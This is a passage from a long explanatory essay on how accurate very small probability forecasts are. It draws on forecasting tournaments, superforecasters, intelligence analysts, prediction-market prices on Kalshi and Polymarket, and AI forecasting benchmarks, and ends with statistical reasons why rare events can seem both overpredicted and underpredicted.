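Nineteen percent of the forecasts were 0 or 100 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in Moore and colleagues' data, which cover one year less, exclude most superforecasters and include questions with more than two answers. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, and a forecaster who uses only multiples of five can't give a probability between 0 and 5 percent.

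With seven equal bins, the lowest bin covers forecasts from 0 to 14 percent and rounds them all to about 7 percent. The table shows how this changed the scores. The same figures apply to the highest bin, because a low probability that an event will happen implies a high probability that it won't.

| Group | Score | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Brier | 85.8% worse | 32.2% worse |
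| Superforecasters | Logarithmic | 70.4% worse | 55.0% worse |
| All forecasters | Brier | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better |
| All forecasters | Logarithmic | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |

Replacing every forecast from 0 to 14 percent with 7 percent would therefore not have made the forecasters as a whole less accurate on a typical question, but it would have made superforecasters considerably less accurate. The average change in superforecasters' logarithmic score was not statistically significant, but their other three results were.

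This still doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 1 percent from 5 percent. Ana, Ben and Dev, the invented forecasters from the opening example, show why. Each answered 1,000 questions, and 30 of the events happened. The table below shows how their Brier scores change when every forecast becomes 7.1 percent, the midpoint of the bin, and when every forecast becomes 3 percent, their own average.

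| Forecaster | Every forecast becomes 7.1% | Every forecast becomes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who can tell 1% from 5% | 7.4% worse | 1.4% worse |
| Ben, who always says 3% | 5.9% worse | no change |
| Dev, who says 1% and 5% but can't tell them apart | 4.5% worse | 1.4% better |

All three do worse at 7.1 percent, even Dev, because it is too high for events that happen 3 percent of the time. So the superforecasters' loss shows that their small forecasts were generally closer than 7 percent to how often the events happened, but not that they could sort the events within the bin. Replacing forecasts with their own average tests sorting better, since only Ana then does worse. Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to averages of the actual forecasts and report that their findings held, but their percentages for the lowest bin come from rounding to midpoints.

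The percentages also make the losses look bigger than they are. When an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 0 to 7.1 percent adds only 0.005 to the Brier score, but that is a large relative change if the original score was close to perfect. Suppose someone forecasts 0 percent for many events, and one in 1,000 of them happens. Their average Brier score is 0.001, and rounding their forecasts to 7.1 percent makes it six times as high.

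Many of the extreme forecasts were also easy. Friedman and colleagues counted 109,240 "lay-ups" (12 percent of the data), which are forecasts of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent made within two weeks of a question's closing. They analysed these separately and found that rounding generally reduced accuracy at every time horizon, so lay-ups don't explain the overall result. But this check covered the whole scale, and every lay-up falls in one of the two end bins, so lay-ups may still account for much of the superforecasters' loss there.

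The closest thing to a direct test rounds forecasts to the scale that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends to analysts. The lowest of its seven unequal bins runs from 1 to 5 percent and the highest from 95 to 99, and the researchers put forecasts of 0 and 100 in those bins too. Both 1 percent and 4 percent therefore become 3 percent. Rounding worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 6.1 percent on average, with a median of 1.7 percent. For all forecasters, the average was 0.7 percent and the median 0.9 percent.

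With seven equal bins, the superforecasters lost 40.4 percent on average across the whole scale, with a median of 10.2 percent. Most of that loss disappeared when the scale had a narrow bin at each end, even though some of the bins in between were wider. Much of the superforecasters' advantage near zero therefore seems to have come simply from knowing that an event had a probability below 5 percent.

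It is still unclear whether these forecasters could distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent. The 6.1 percent figure pools all seven bins, so part of it comes from the middle of the scale and another part from forecasts of 0. For events that happen once in 1,000 times, changing a forecast from 0 to 3 percent raises the Brier score by 84 percent. Forecasts of exactly 5 percent fell on the boundary between two bins, and the researchers rounded them up or down at random, so about half of them left the lowest bin.

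But a small loss from rounding doesn't prove that superforecasters lack the skill either. Ana sorts her events perfectly, yet rounding all her forecasts to 3 percent worsens her Brier score by only 1.4 percent. The score penalises errors of this size so lightly that the test could easily miss a real ability to tell 1 percent from 5 percent.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bins each person needed before rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. Superforecasters needed an average of 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide, so the lowest would contain both 1 and 5 percent. In a similar test described in a 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10 percent made them significantly less accurate. That rounding turns both 1 and 4 percent into 0, but it also changes 36 percent to 40, and the overall result doesn't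 show which changes reduced accuracy.

### Superforecasters' calibration

Superforecasters were chosen for their high scores, and some of them must have been lucky. If luck had been the main reason, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two consecutive years, over hundreds of questions. This is good evidence of general skill, but weaker evidence of skill near 0 and 100 percent, because forecasts in those ranges have little influence on an average Brier score.

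Karvetski (2021) compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public in *Superforecasters*, an analysis for Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions. The two groups answered 108 questions that appeared both on the company's platform and on Good Judgment Open, its public site. The questions stayed open for 214 days on average.

The public's forecasts near zero averaged 0.4 percent, but 6.5 percent of those outcomes happened, about sixteen times the forecast rate. Karvetski reports no such pattern among the superforecasters. Across all probabilities, their forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the public. Karvetski concludes that clients can take a superforecaster's probability at face value.

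If the superforecasters' error near zero were also 1.4 points, the events they gave 1 percent would happen at most 2.4 percent of the time and those they gave 5 percent at least 3.6 percent of the time, so the two groups would still differ in frequency. The 1.4-point figure is the most encouraging sign in the tournament literature that good forecasters can tell 1 percent from 5 percent.

The reported error is an average, and the error could be larger for forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. The paper gives no separate results for 1 and 5 percent, and 108 questions are too few to include many rare events. If half the questions had received forecasts of 1 percent and the other half 5 percent, perfect calibration would mean only about three events on average, 0.5 in the first half and 2.7 in the second. Some questions had several possible answers, which adds outcomes, but only one answer to each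 question could come true.

The comparison with the public also somewhat favors the superforecasters. They were professionals who answered an average of 25 of the questions each and updated their forecasts often, while members of the public answered fewer than three. A visitor who enters 0 percent and never returns will look overconfident if later news makes the event more likely. This could explain part of the public's poor record near zero, although it doesn't make the superforecasters' own calibration any worse.

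Superforecasters also disagreed with one another. When several of them forecast the same question on the same day, the standard deviation of their forecasts averaged 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the public. Even the superforecasters' figure is larger than the 4-point gap between 1 and 5 percent. Disagreements are probably smaller near zero, where there is less room for them, but one superforecaster's choice of 1 percent over 4 may still mean little. With about 25 questions each, none of them had a long enough record to show otherwise.

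### Experts, analysts and officials

The political experts whose forecasts Philip Tetlock collected for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) were much more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which he later helped to run. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, by more than 20 on long-term forecasts in their own fields, and by about 3 on short-term forecasts outside them.

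The forecasts in that comparison differed both in time horizon and in whether the expert knew the field, so it can't show how much of the extra overconfidence came from the longer horizon. The experts also lacked the training, practice, feedback and rewards for accuracy that the volunteers had. Still, the results give no reason to assume that good calibration on forecasts a few months ahead will hold for forecasts many years ahead.

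Canadian intelligence analysts made the opposite mistake by being too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 forecasts from a unit of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts covered events up to about a year ahead, and 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. But events the analysts called unlikely happened less often than they said, and events they called likely happened more often.

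Mandel and Barnes corrected for this with a formula that multiplies the log odds of every forecast by a fixed number. The best-fitting number was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 25 percent into 8 percent and one of 10 percent into 0.8 percent. The correction reduced the average gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.2. The 0.8 percent comes from a curve fitted to the whole scale, not from a count of how many events given 10 percent happened. But it suggests that when these analysts said 10 percent, the true figure was often far lower.

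The analysts' scale may be part of the reason. It had nine values, with none between 0 and 10 percent. An analyst who believed the probability was 3 percent had to choose 0 or 10, and someone who must defend a report to managers and senior officials might well prefer 10. Because the scale included neither 1 nor 5 percent, the study can't show whether the analysts could tell them apart.

The choice of events probably matters too. IARPA tried to remove unlikely events from its tournament, but the Canadian analysts could write about whatever they thought their readers needed to know. One of their forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Wars between states are rare, so the events in a collection of such forecasts could easily happen less than 10 percent of the time.

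Easy topics don't seem to be the whole explanation, though. The analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that the researchers' coders rated as harder. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

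Officials who answer quickly get very different results. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges that serve NATO members and their partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they said 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

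Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were even more overconfident on the questions about the future. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the officials were giving quick answers to a survey, while the Canadian forecasts came from long reports that managers and colleagues had reviewed. But together they show that "10 percent" can mean something near 1 percent from one group of security professionals and near 30 percent from another.

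The officials' errors were also larger at high probabilities than at low ones. Statements they gave 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time, while statements they gave 90 percent were false 43 percent of the time. The gap was wider when the officials used words instead of numbers. Statements with a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time, while "almost certain" ones were false 32 percent of the time. If tournament volunteers share this tendency, the 16 percent failure rate for forecasts they made with certainty combines a lower rate for "this won't happen" with a higher rate for "this will". Moore and colleagues' method can't separate the two.

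There is less evidence on American intelligence, and it is mixed. Friedman describes a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time. Another study, of 99 forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The Canadian unit's caution may not be typical of intelligence agencies.

### One percent against five, over a few months

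The tournament records are evidence against taking ordinary volunteers' very small probabilities literally. Events they called impossible happened more often than events they gave a 5 percent chance, at least on IARPA's screened questions. Their forecasts between 0 and 14 percent were typically no more accurate than if they had all been 7 percent. People who chose 1 or 2 percent may have done better than those who chose 0, but neither Moore and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues report separate results for those people.

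Superforecasters as a group did much better. Their small forecasts were clearly more accurate than a forecast of 7 percent would have been, and Karvetski found no sign that events they put near zero happened more often than they forecast. It is reasonable to infer from these results, which cover wider ranges of probability, that events they give 1 percent happen less often than events they give 5 percent. But nobody has enough resolved questions from any one superforecaster to test this for that person.

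These findings also apply only to short periods. The forecasts in Friedman and colleagues' data were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. If a risk is constant, a 1 percent chance over 76 days amounts to almost 5 percent over a year, so even the rare events in these tournaments were not especially rare by the standards of long-term risk. A 1 percent chance spread evenly over the rest of the century comes to roughly 1 in 40,000 for any 76 days, which a forecaster entering whole percentages would have had to round to zero.

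## Larger samples: prediction markets, forecasting platforms and AI forecasters

Prediction markets have settled far more questions than any forecasting tournament has asked. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 5 cents can be read as a 5 percent forecast, and researchers can now use hundreds of thousands of outcomes to check whether prices match how often events happen.

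In many betting markets, cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones win more often. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, a term from the racetracks where they first documented it.

### What a 5-cent contract is worth

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price of each day for up to ten days before a market closed. Someone who buys "yes" at 5 cents trades with someone who pays 95 cents for "no", so each trade supplies two prices. This produced 313,972 prices, 106,209 of them between 1 and 10 cents.

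Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of the buyer's money on average, after fees. That average is a poor guide to 5-cent contracts, because a win rate half a percentage point below the price loses the buyer half of a 1-cent stake but only a twentieth of a 10-cent one. A line that the researchers fitted to all the "yes" contracts is a better guide: the average profit, in cents, is −1.736 + 0.034 × price. At 5 cents that is a loss of about 1.6 cents, so the contract wins about 3.4 percent of the time. The same line gives 3.5 percent for a "no" contract at 5 cents. These figures are rough, since the line implies an impossible negative win rate at 1 cent. Bürgi and colleagues use 3 percent in their own illustration.

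During this period Kalshi charged a fee to anyone who accepted an existing offer. The fee was 0.07 × P × (1−P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and Kalshi rounded the total up to the next cent. A buyer of 100 contracts at 5 cents paid 5 dollars plus a fee of 34 cents.

| True win rate | Average payout on 100 contracts | Loss before the fee | Loss after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
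| 5% | $5.00 | 0% | 6% |
| 3.4% | $3.40 | 32% | 36% |
| 3% | $3.00 | 40% | 44% |
| 1% | $1.00 | 80% | 81% |

So buyers of 5-cent contracts on Kalshi lose roughly a third of their stake on average. The price looks more accurate as a forecast than that loss suggests. These contracts pay out about 3.4 percent of the time, which on the log-odds scale is only about a quarter of the way from 5 percent to 1 percent. The bias also seemed weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024.

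### Polymarket gives three answers

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) is the largest study of the bias so far, covering 591,187 resolved Polymarket contracts and about 100 million purchases below 10 cents. The average return on those purchases is positive or negative depending on how it is calculated.

| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval |
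|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each event, with its contracts pooled | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had a separate contract for each candidate. Returns on longshots tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money. For a low-priced contract picked at random, the relevant figure is in the first row, which shows a real bias but a much smaller one than on Kalshi.

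The dollar-weighted loss of 19.3 percent corresponds to a small error in percentage points. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report that these contracts won 0.23 points less often than their prices implied. Together, these figures imply that the average price was about 1.2 cents and that about 1.0 percent of the contracts bought paid out. The interval for the error includes zero. The estimate is this uncertain even with 100 million purchases because a few heavily traded events dominate the total, as a few surprises could in the tournament data.

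When each contract counts equally, buyers lost money even though the contracts won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because the same error in points is a much larger share of a 1-cent price than of a 9-cent price, so overpricing among the cheapest contracts outweighed underpricing elsewhere. A calibration graph in percentage points would have shown no overprediction.

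Returns on longshots also varied by subject. With each contract weighted equally, bets on longshots lost 16 percent in politics and 15 percent in crypto. With each dollar weighted equally, they lost 46 percent in politics and 13 percent in crypto. In sports they made money on both measures, though neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

### The same price a month ahead and an hour ahead

How closely prices match outcomes also depends on the time left before the deadline. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le 2026) used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to estimate the multiplier that would bring a price's log odds into line with what happened. A multiplier above 1 means prices were too close to 50 percent, so longshots cost too much. Averaged over Kalshi's markets, the multiplier is 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

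The table applies some of Le's multipliers for Kalshi to a price of 5 cents. It leaves out the formula's second term, which corrects for a general lean toward "yes" or "no".

| Market | Time left | Multiplier | Chance implied by 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1 week to 1 month | 1.83 | 0.5% |
| Sports | Over 1 month | 1.74 | 0.6% |
| Sports | 1 to 2 days | 1.08 | 4% |
| Weather | Under 1 hour | 0.69 | 12% |

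The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size. Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, so 5 cents lies at the edge of the data, and trades in the middle of the scale largely determine the multipliers. In the last week before a political market closes, Le's multiplier would again turn 5 cents into about 0.5 percent, while the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to political contracts over the last ten days gives about 3 percent. A cheap political contract with weeks to run is probably less likely to pay out than its price implies, but neither study establishes whether 5 cents should be read as 3 percent or 1 percent.

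In weather markets, the bias reverses near the deadline. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed 21,697 contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the hottest hour, contracts priced at up to 10 cents were too expensive by about 0.9 percentage points. A few hours before the hottest hour, they were slightly too cheap, and contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents had become too expensive by about 10 percentage points. Traders who were nearly certain were overconfident, much like the tournament volunteers who said 100 percent.

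### How a 1 percent event can cost 5 cents

Suppose well-informed people all agree that an event has a 1 percent chance of happening within a year, but "yes" costs 5 cents. Betting against it means paying 95 cents for a contract worth 99 cents on average after a year, a return of 4.2 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest on the stake, the bet earns almost nothing extra. The two returns are equal when "yes" costs 4.8 cents. Kalshi's former fee would raise that break-even price to just over 5 cents.

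| Time until the contract pays | Highest "yes" price not worth betting against |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.1 cents |
| 3 months | 2.0 cents |
| 6 months | 2.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents |

The table ignores fees and risk. An informed buyer of "yes" would pay at most about 1 cent. Between 1 cent and the figure in the table, informed people have no reason to trade on either side, so the remaining buyers can set the price. A contract with six months or a year to run can therefore trade at 3 to 5 cents even if people generally believe the chance is 1 percent.

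Tied-up capital explains why nobody pushes such a price down, but not who keeps it up. It also can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi, where Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days of trading. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets on longshots lost money in markets without reported fees, and the losses were no smaller where traders could use the same collateral for several outcomes of an event.

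Even if prices are right, fees worsen the returns on longshots relative to favourites. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows in a model that a market with fees has a form of favourite-longshot bias. Under Kalshi's formula, for example, the fee is about a third of a cent per contract at a price of either 5 or 95 cents. That is over 6 percent of the buyer's outlay at 5 cents but under 0.4 percent at 95 cents.

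Some buyers probably want a small chance of a large win for its own sake, as with a lottery ticket. The best sign of this comes from parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analyzed 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that parlays across different games cost more than the prices of the individual bets imply, and that the excess grows with each added bet. But buyers who misjudge how quickly the chance of winning falls with each added bet would produce the same result, so it doesn't settle whether buyers enjoy the gamble or get the probability wrong.

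Bürgi and colleagues think that mistaken beliefs must play some part. Their model lets traders disagree with one another and choose whether to post offers or accept them. It fits the observed returns only if the average belief is somewhat closer to 50 percent than the true probability is. In their preferred version, the average belief is 9 percent of the way from the true probability to 50 percent. They call this bias modest, which is accurate in the middle of the scale, but it is large near zero, where the average trader in the model gives a 1 percent event a 5.4 percent chance. The researchers fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, so the 5.4 percent figure is not a measurement.

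*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, found that in markets about a particular person or company, people overpaid for "yes" at every price, not just low ones. The traders who had posted the offers won on 63 percent of contracts and made 1.9 cents per contract.

Professional investors could correct some of these errors, and Bürgi and colleagues suggest why they haven't. Even in the busiest tenth of Kalshi's markets, the average contract attracted only about $526,000 in total before it closed. The bets are also risky, since one loss on a 95-cent contract wipes out the profit from 19 wins. And prices come in whole cents, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event can't trade below 1 cent.

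### Platforms without real money

Metaculus asks people for a probability directly. Nobody has to tie up money to move a forecast from 5 percent to 1 percent, so its forecasts should be closer than market prices to what people believe, down to the platform's limit of 0.1 percent. Manifold is a market that uses play money. A trader who bets against an event priced at 5 percent still has to stake 95 units to win 5, and can't use them for a more rewarding bet in the meantime, so part of the capital problem remains.

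Both platforms publish calibration graphs, but to interpret the lowest point on a graph, readers need to know how many questions it covers. If 2 events happen in 100 questions forecast at 5 percent or less, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 7 percent, which includes both 1 and 5. If 20 happen in 1,000, it runs from 1.2 to 3.1 percent and excludes both. The timing of the forecasts matters just as much. On Kalshi, errors dropped steeply on a market's last day, so a graph of closing forecasts will overstate how accurate the platform is months ahead.

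### AI forecasters: better averages, doubtful extremes

AI models are the easiest forecasters to test, because they can answer any number of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark, ForecastBench, that tests them on 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and templates generate the rest from data series such as share prices and riot counts. Some of the generated questions call for probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month.

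In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Errors on probabilities near zero barely change an average Brier score. A model that said 5 percent whenever the true probability was 1 percent would worsen its average by less than a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. It could therefore close the whole gap by improving on other questions and still make this error.

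Another problem is that models can copy market forecasts. One version of the test gives them the current market forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. On 26 of 122 questions, the model returned the market's exact number. A model that copies the market also copies its errors, so if the market gives 4 percent to a 1 percent event, the model will too.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced a separate test on Kalshi questions because ForecastBench mainly measures accuracy, not calibration. Models have often been poorly calibrated when tested. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), the probabilities stated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 10.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a human baseline. Platt scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's log odds,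 cut the model's error to 3.4 points.

The correction did not improve discrimination. Given a random event that happened and a random one that didn't, Claude gave the first a higher probability 72 percent of the time both before and after the correction, compared with 96 percent for humans. Rescaling could fix some of the model's errors, as it could Cora's in the opening example, but it could not supply the information the model lacked. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.5 both date from the first half of 2025 and are well behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

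Recent evidence points more often to overly extreme probabilities from AI models than to overly cautious ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that leading models' probabilities on market questions exceed the observed frequencies. Versions that reason at length are worse calibrated, because the extra reasoning raises their confidence without adding evidence. The survey also describes work in which researchers got better-calibrated probabilities from a model's internal activity than from the number it wrote down.

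In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, 38 percent of the prize winners who responded said they set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, and winners who did so tended to score higher. Bots sometimes misread an open question as already settled and enter a near-certain forecast, and one such mistake can wipe out a season's gains. Limits are therefore sensible in a tournament, but they also mean that a bot's lowest forecast may reflect the minimum its maker set rather than the probability the bot estimated.

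### A dispute over parity

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment Inc.'s reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company also objects that many of the questions can be answered from a database, unlike those its clients ask, and that nobody has shown how much the top systems rely on market prices.

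The criticism of the baseline is sound but limited. Bastani and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that shared questions with both. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute's claim is also weaker than it sounds. "Statistically indistinguishable" means that the test found no clear difference in average scores, but accuracy could still differ greatly on very small and very large probabilities.

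In Good Judgment's best example, its superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut at 100 percent before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025. The market stayed in the low 90s, and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90 before catching up. The Fed cut rates. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, while the AI relied so heavily on market prices that it could not identify where the market was wrong.

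This is weak evidence that the superforecasters were right to say 100. The outcome favours a forecast of 100 over one of 92 by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so if each decision were really 92 percent predictable, a forecaster who always said 100 would still have a perfect year about half the time. But the AI was less extreme than the humans here, so the overconfidence that other researchers report isn't universal.

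In Metaculus's comparisons, professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots, which avoids the frozen baseline. The professionals beat the bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four results could have been due to chance. These contests, too, compared only overall scores.

### What daily feedback can do

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, an advantage that everyone else in this field lacks. The US National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, and its forecasters have long been the textbook example of good calibration. A forecaster who says 1 percent on 60 days a year and 5 percent on another 60 would collect the 280 cases of each that a proper test requires in under five years. The test would take somewhat longer if it allowed for the fact that neighbouring days resemble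 each other. The superforecasters in Karvetski's study, by contrast, answered about 25 questions each.

Frequent outcomes don't guarantee good calibration, though. Polymarket's temperature traders see a result in every city every day, yet their favourites were still priced 10 points too high a few hours before the temperature peaked. Besides feedback, rain forecasters have computer models that supply a starting estimate and decades of records of how often it rained in similar conditions. A person estimating the probability of a coup or a new pandemic has a much shorter record and may wait years for a single outcome.

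## Why rare events are overpredicted while certainty is overstated

Two findings about probability judgment seem to contradict each other. People give rare events too much probability, which suggests that small forecasts should be lower. The longshot prices on Kalshi are one possible example. But events that people call nearly impossible happen too often, which suggests that small forecasts should be higher. For example, the tournament volunteers who were completely certain were right only 84 percent of the time.

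Both can be true of the same forecaster, because researchers arrive at them by sorting the data in different ways.

### One record sorted two ways

Suppose Hugo forecasts 1,000 events, of which 900 have a true chance of 1 percent and 100 have a true chance of 20 percent. He always says either 1 or 20 percent, and he mistakes one kind of event for the other a tenth of the time.

| | Given 1% | Given 20% | Average forecast |
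|---|---|---|---|
| 900 events with a true chance of 1% | 810 | 90 | 2.9% |
| 100 events with a true chance of 20% | 10 | 90 | 18.1% |
| Events expected to happen | 10.1 of 820 | 18.9 of 180 | |
| Frequency | 1.2% | 10.5% | |

In the rows, which group events by their true chance, Hugo gives the 1 percent events 2.9 percent on average, so he overpredicts rare events almost threefold. The columns group the same events by his forecast. Events he gives 1 percent happen 1.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than he says, and events he gives 20 percent happen only 10.5 percent of the time.

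Hugo misjudges the same share of 1 percent events as of 20 percent events, and he is neither drawn to dramatic outcomes nor overconfident. But his errors can only be too high on 1 percent events and too low on 20 percent events. Half of the events he gives 20 percent are really 1 percent events, because there were nine times as many 1 percent events for him to misjudge.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reconciled two bodies of research. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions had grouped judgments by the true probability and found them too close to 50 percent, while those studying calibration had grouped outcomes by the stated probability and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on how they grouped it. They then reproduced both with a model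 in which people have a true judgment but random error alters the number they state.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to sort events by their true chance. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, did this for basketball shots by reanalysing an experiment in which 45 people stated their confidence before throwing from each of 12 spots. Budescu and Johnson estimated the chance of each shot going in from the thrower, the distance and the side of the court. No comparable measure exists for coups, so tournament records mostly show how often events happen at a given forecast. The claim that people overrate rare events, however, is often about the forecasts they give for events with a known chance.

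The mix of questions matters as much as the forecaster. The example below keeps Hugo's error rate the same across three different sets of 1,000 questions.

| 1% events | 20% events | Frequency when he says 1% | Frequency when he says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 900 | 10.5% | 19.8% |

On the last set, his 1 percent forecasts look ten times too low, much as IARPA's screening could make a good forecaster look overconfident. A correction that improves forecasts on one set of questions can therefore make them worse on another.

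Random error causes miscalibration only when forecasters don't allow for it. If Hugo knew his own error rate and the mix of questions, he could say 1.2 and 10.5 percent on the first set and be perfectly calibrated.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, estimated the random error in forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rephrased each yes-or-no question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and used the forecasts that stood 30 days before the outcome. Their model separates bias (a general lean toward or away from change) from noise (variation in the forecasts unrelated to what happened). Change occurred about 19 percent of the time. Ordinary forecasters generally overpredicted it, but superforecasters did not.

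Their estimates, put through the model's formula, imply that untrained people working alone gave change an average chance of about 38 percent. Noise without any bias would have produced 26 percent, so random error explains a good part of the overprediction, but a bias toward expecting change explains more. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 21 percent, on questions where change came about 20 percent of the time. Noise hurt accuracy more than bias did. Removing noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half, and removing bias would have cut them by about a quarter. However, the model can't identify the source of the noise, and it counts any random variation unrelated to the outcome as noise.

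Noise of this kind doesn't fully explain the volunteers' certainty. If everyone's forecasts were equally noisy, events given 0 percent should still happen less often than events given 5 percent, but in the tournament they happened more often. Probably the forecasts of people who said 0 were noisier than those of people who said 5.

Noise appears in a record as unexplained scatter. A noisy forecaster gives different numbers for the same question when asked again after forgetting the first answer, and equally informed forecasters disagree. Combining their forecasts should help a lot. If three people with Hugo's error rate make their mistakes independently, their median forecast for the 1 percent events averages 1.5 percent, and events with a median forecast of 20 percent happen 16 percent of the time. Taking the median would not reduce a bias that all three shared.

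### Errors with only one way to go

Smaller errors also distort forecasts near zero. Suppose everyone in a group thinks an event has a 1 percent chance. A third of them say 1 percent, a third aim three points too high and say 4 percent, and a third aim three points too low but can't go below 0, so they say 0 percent. The average forecast is 1.7 percent, which is higher than anyone believes, but the median is still 1 percent.

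Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe the same effect in quizzes with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people. Confidence runs from 50 to 100 percent. If people make errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number, those who say 50 percent will be right more than half the time and those who say 100 percent will sometimes be wrong, even if their underlying judgments are unbiased. Studies routinely find both patterns. A model with such response errors closely matched almost 40,000 answers from the researchers' own laboratory.

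Juslin and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence of a mental bias toward overconfidence in these quizzes. This strong conclusion covers only general knowledge. The other causes below mostly concern the future, which people don't have to imagine when they answer a quiz.

The sign of an end-of-scale effect in a crowd's forecasts is an average closer to 50 percent than the median, with the median closer to how often the events happen. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random error near 0 or 100 pushes the average toward the middle but doesn't move the median. A gap between the average and the median isn't enough to establish the effect, because the few people with high forecasts may know something the others don't. Only the outcomes of many questions can show whether they did.

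### Caution when information is thin

Baron and colleagues' other reason is that each forecaster may know only part of the evidence, so their average forecast for a rare event can be too high even if nobody makes an error. Suppose an event starts with a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Two analysts each know a different piece of independent evidence, and each piece divides the odds by three. Each analyst should say 3.6 percent, so their average is 3.6 percent. Someone who knew both pieces would say 1.2 percent.

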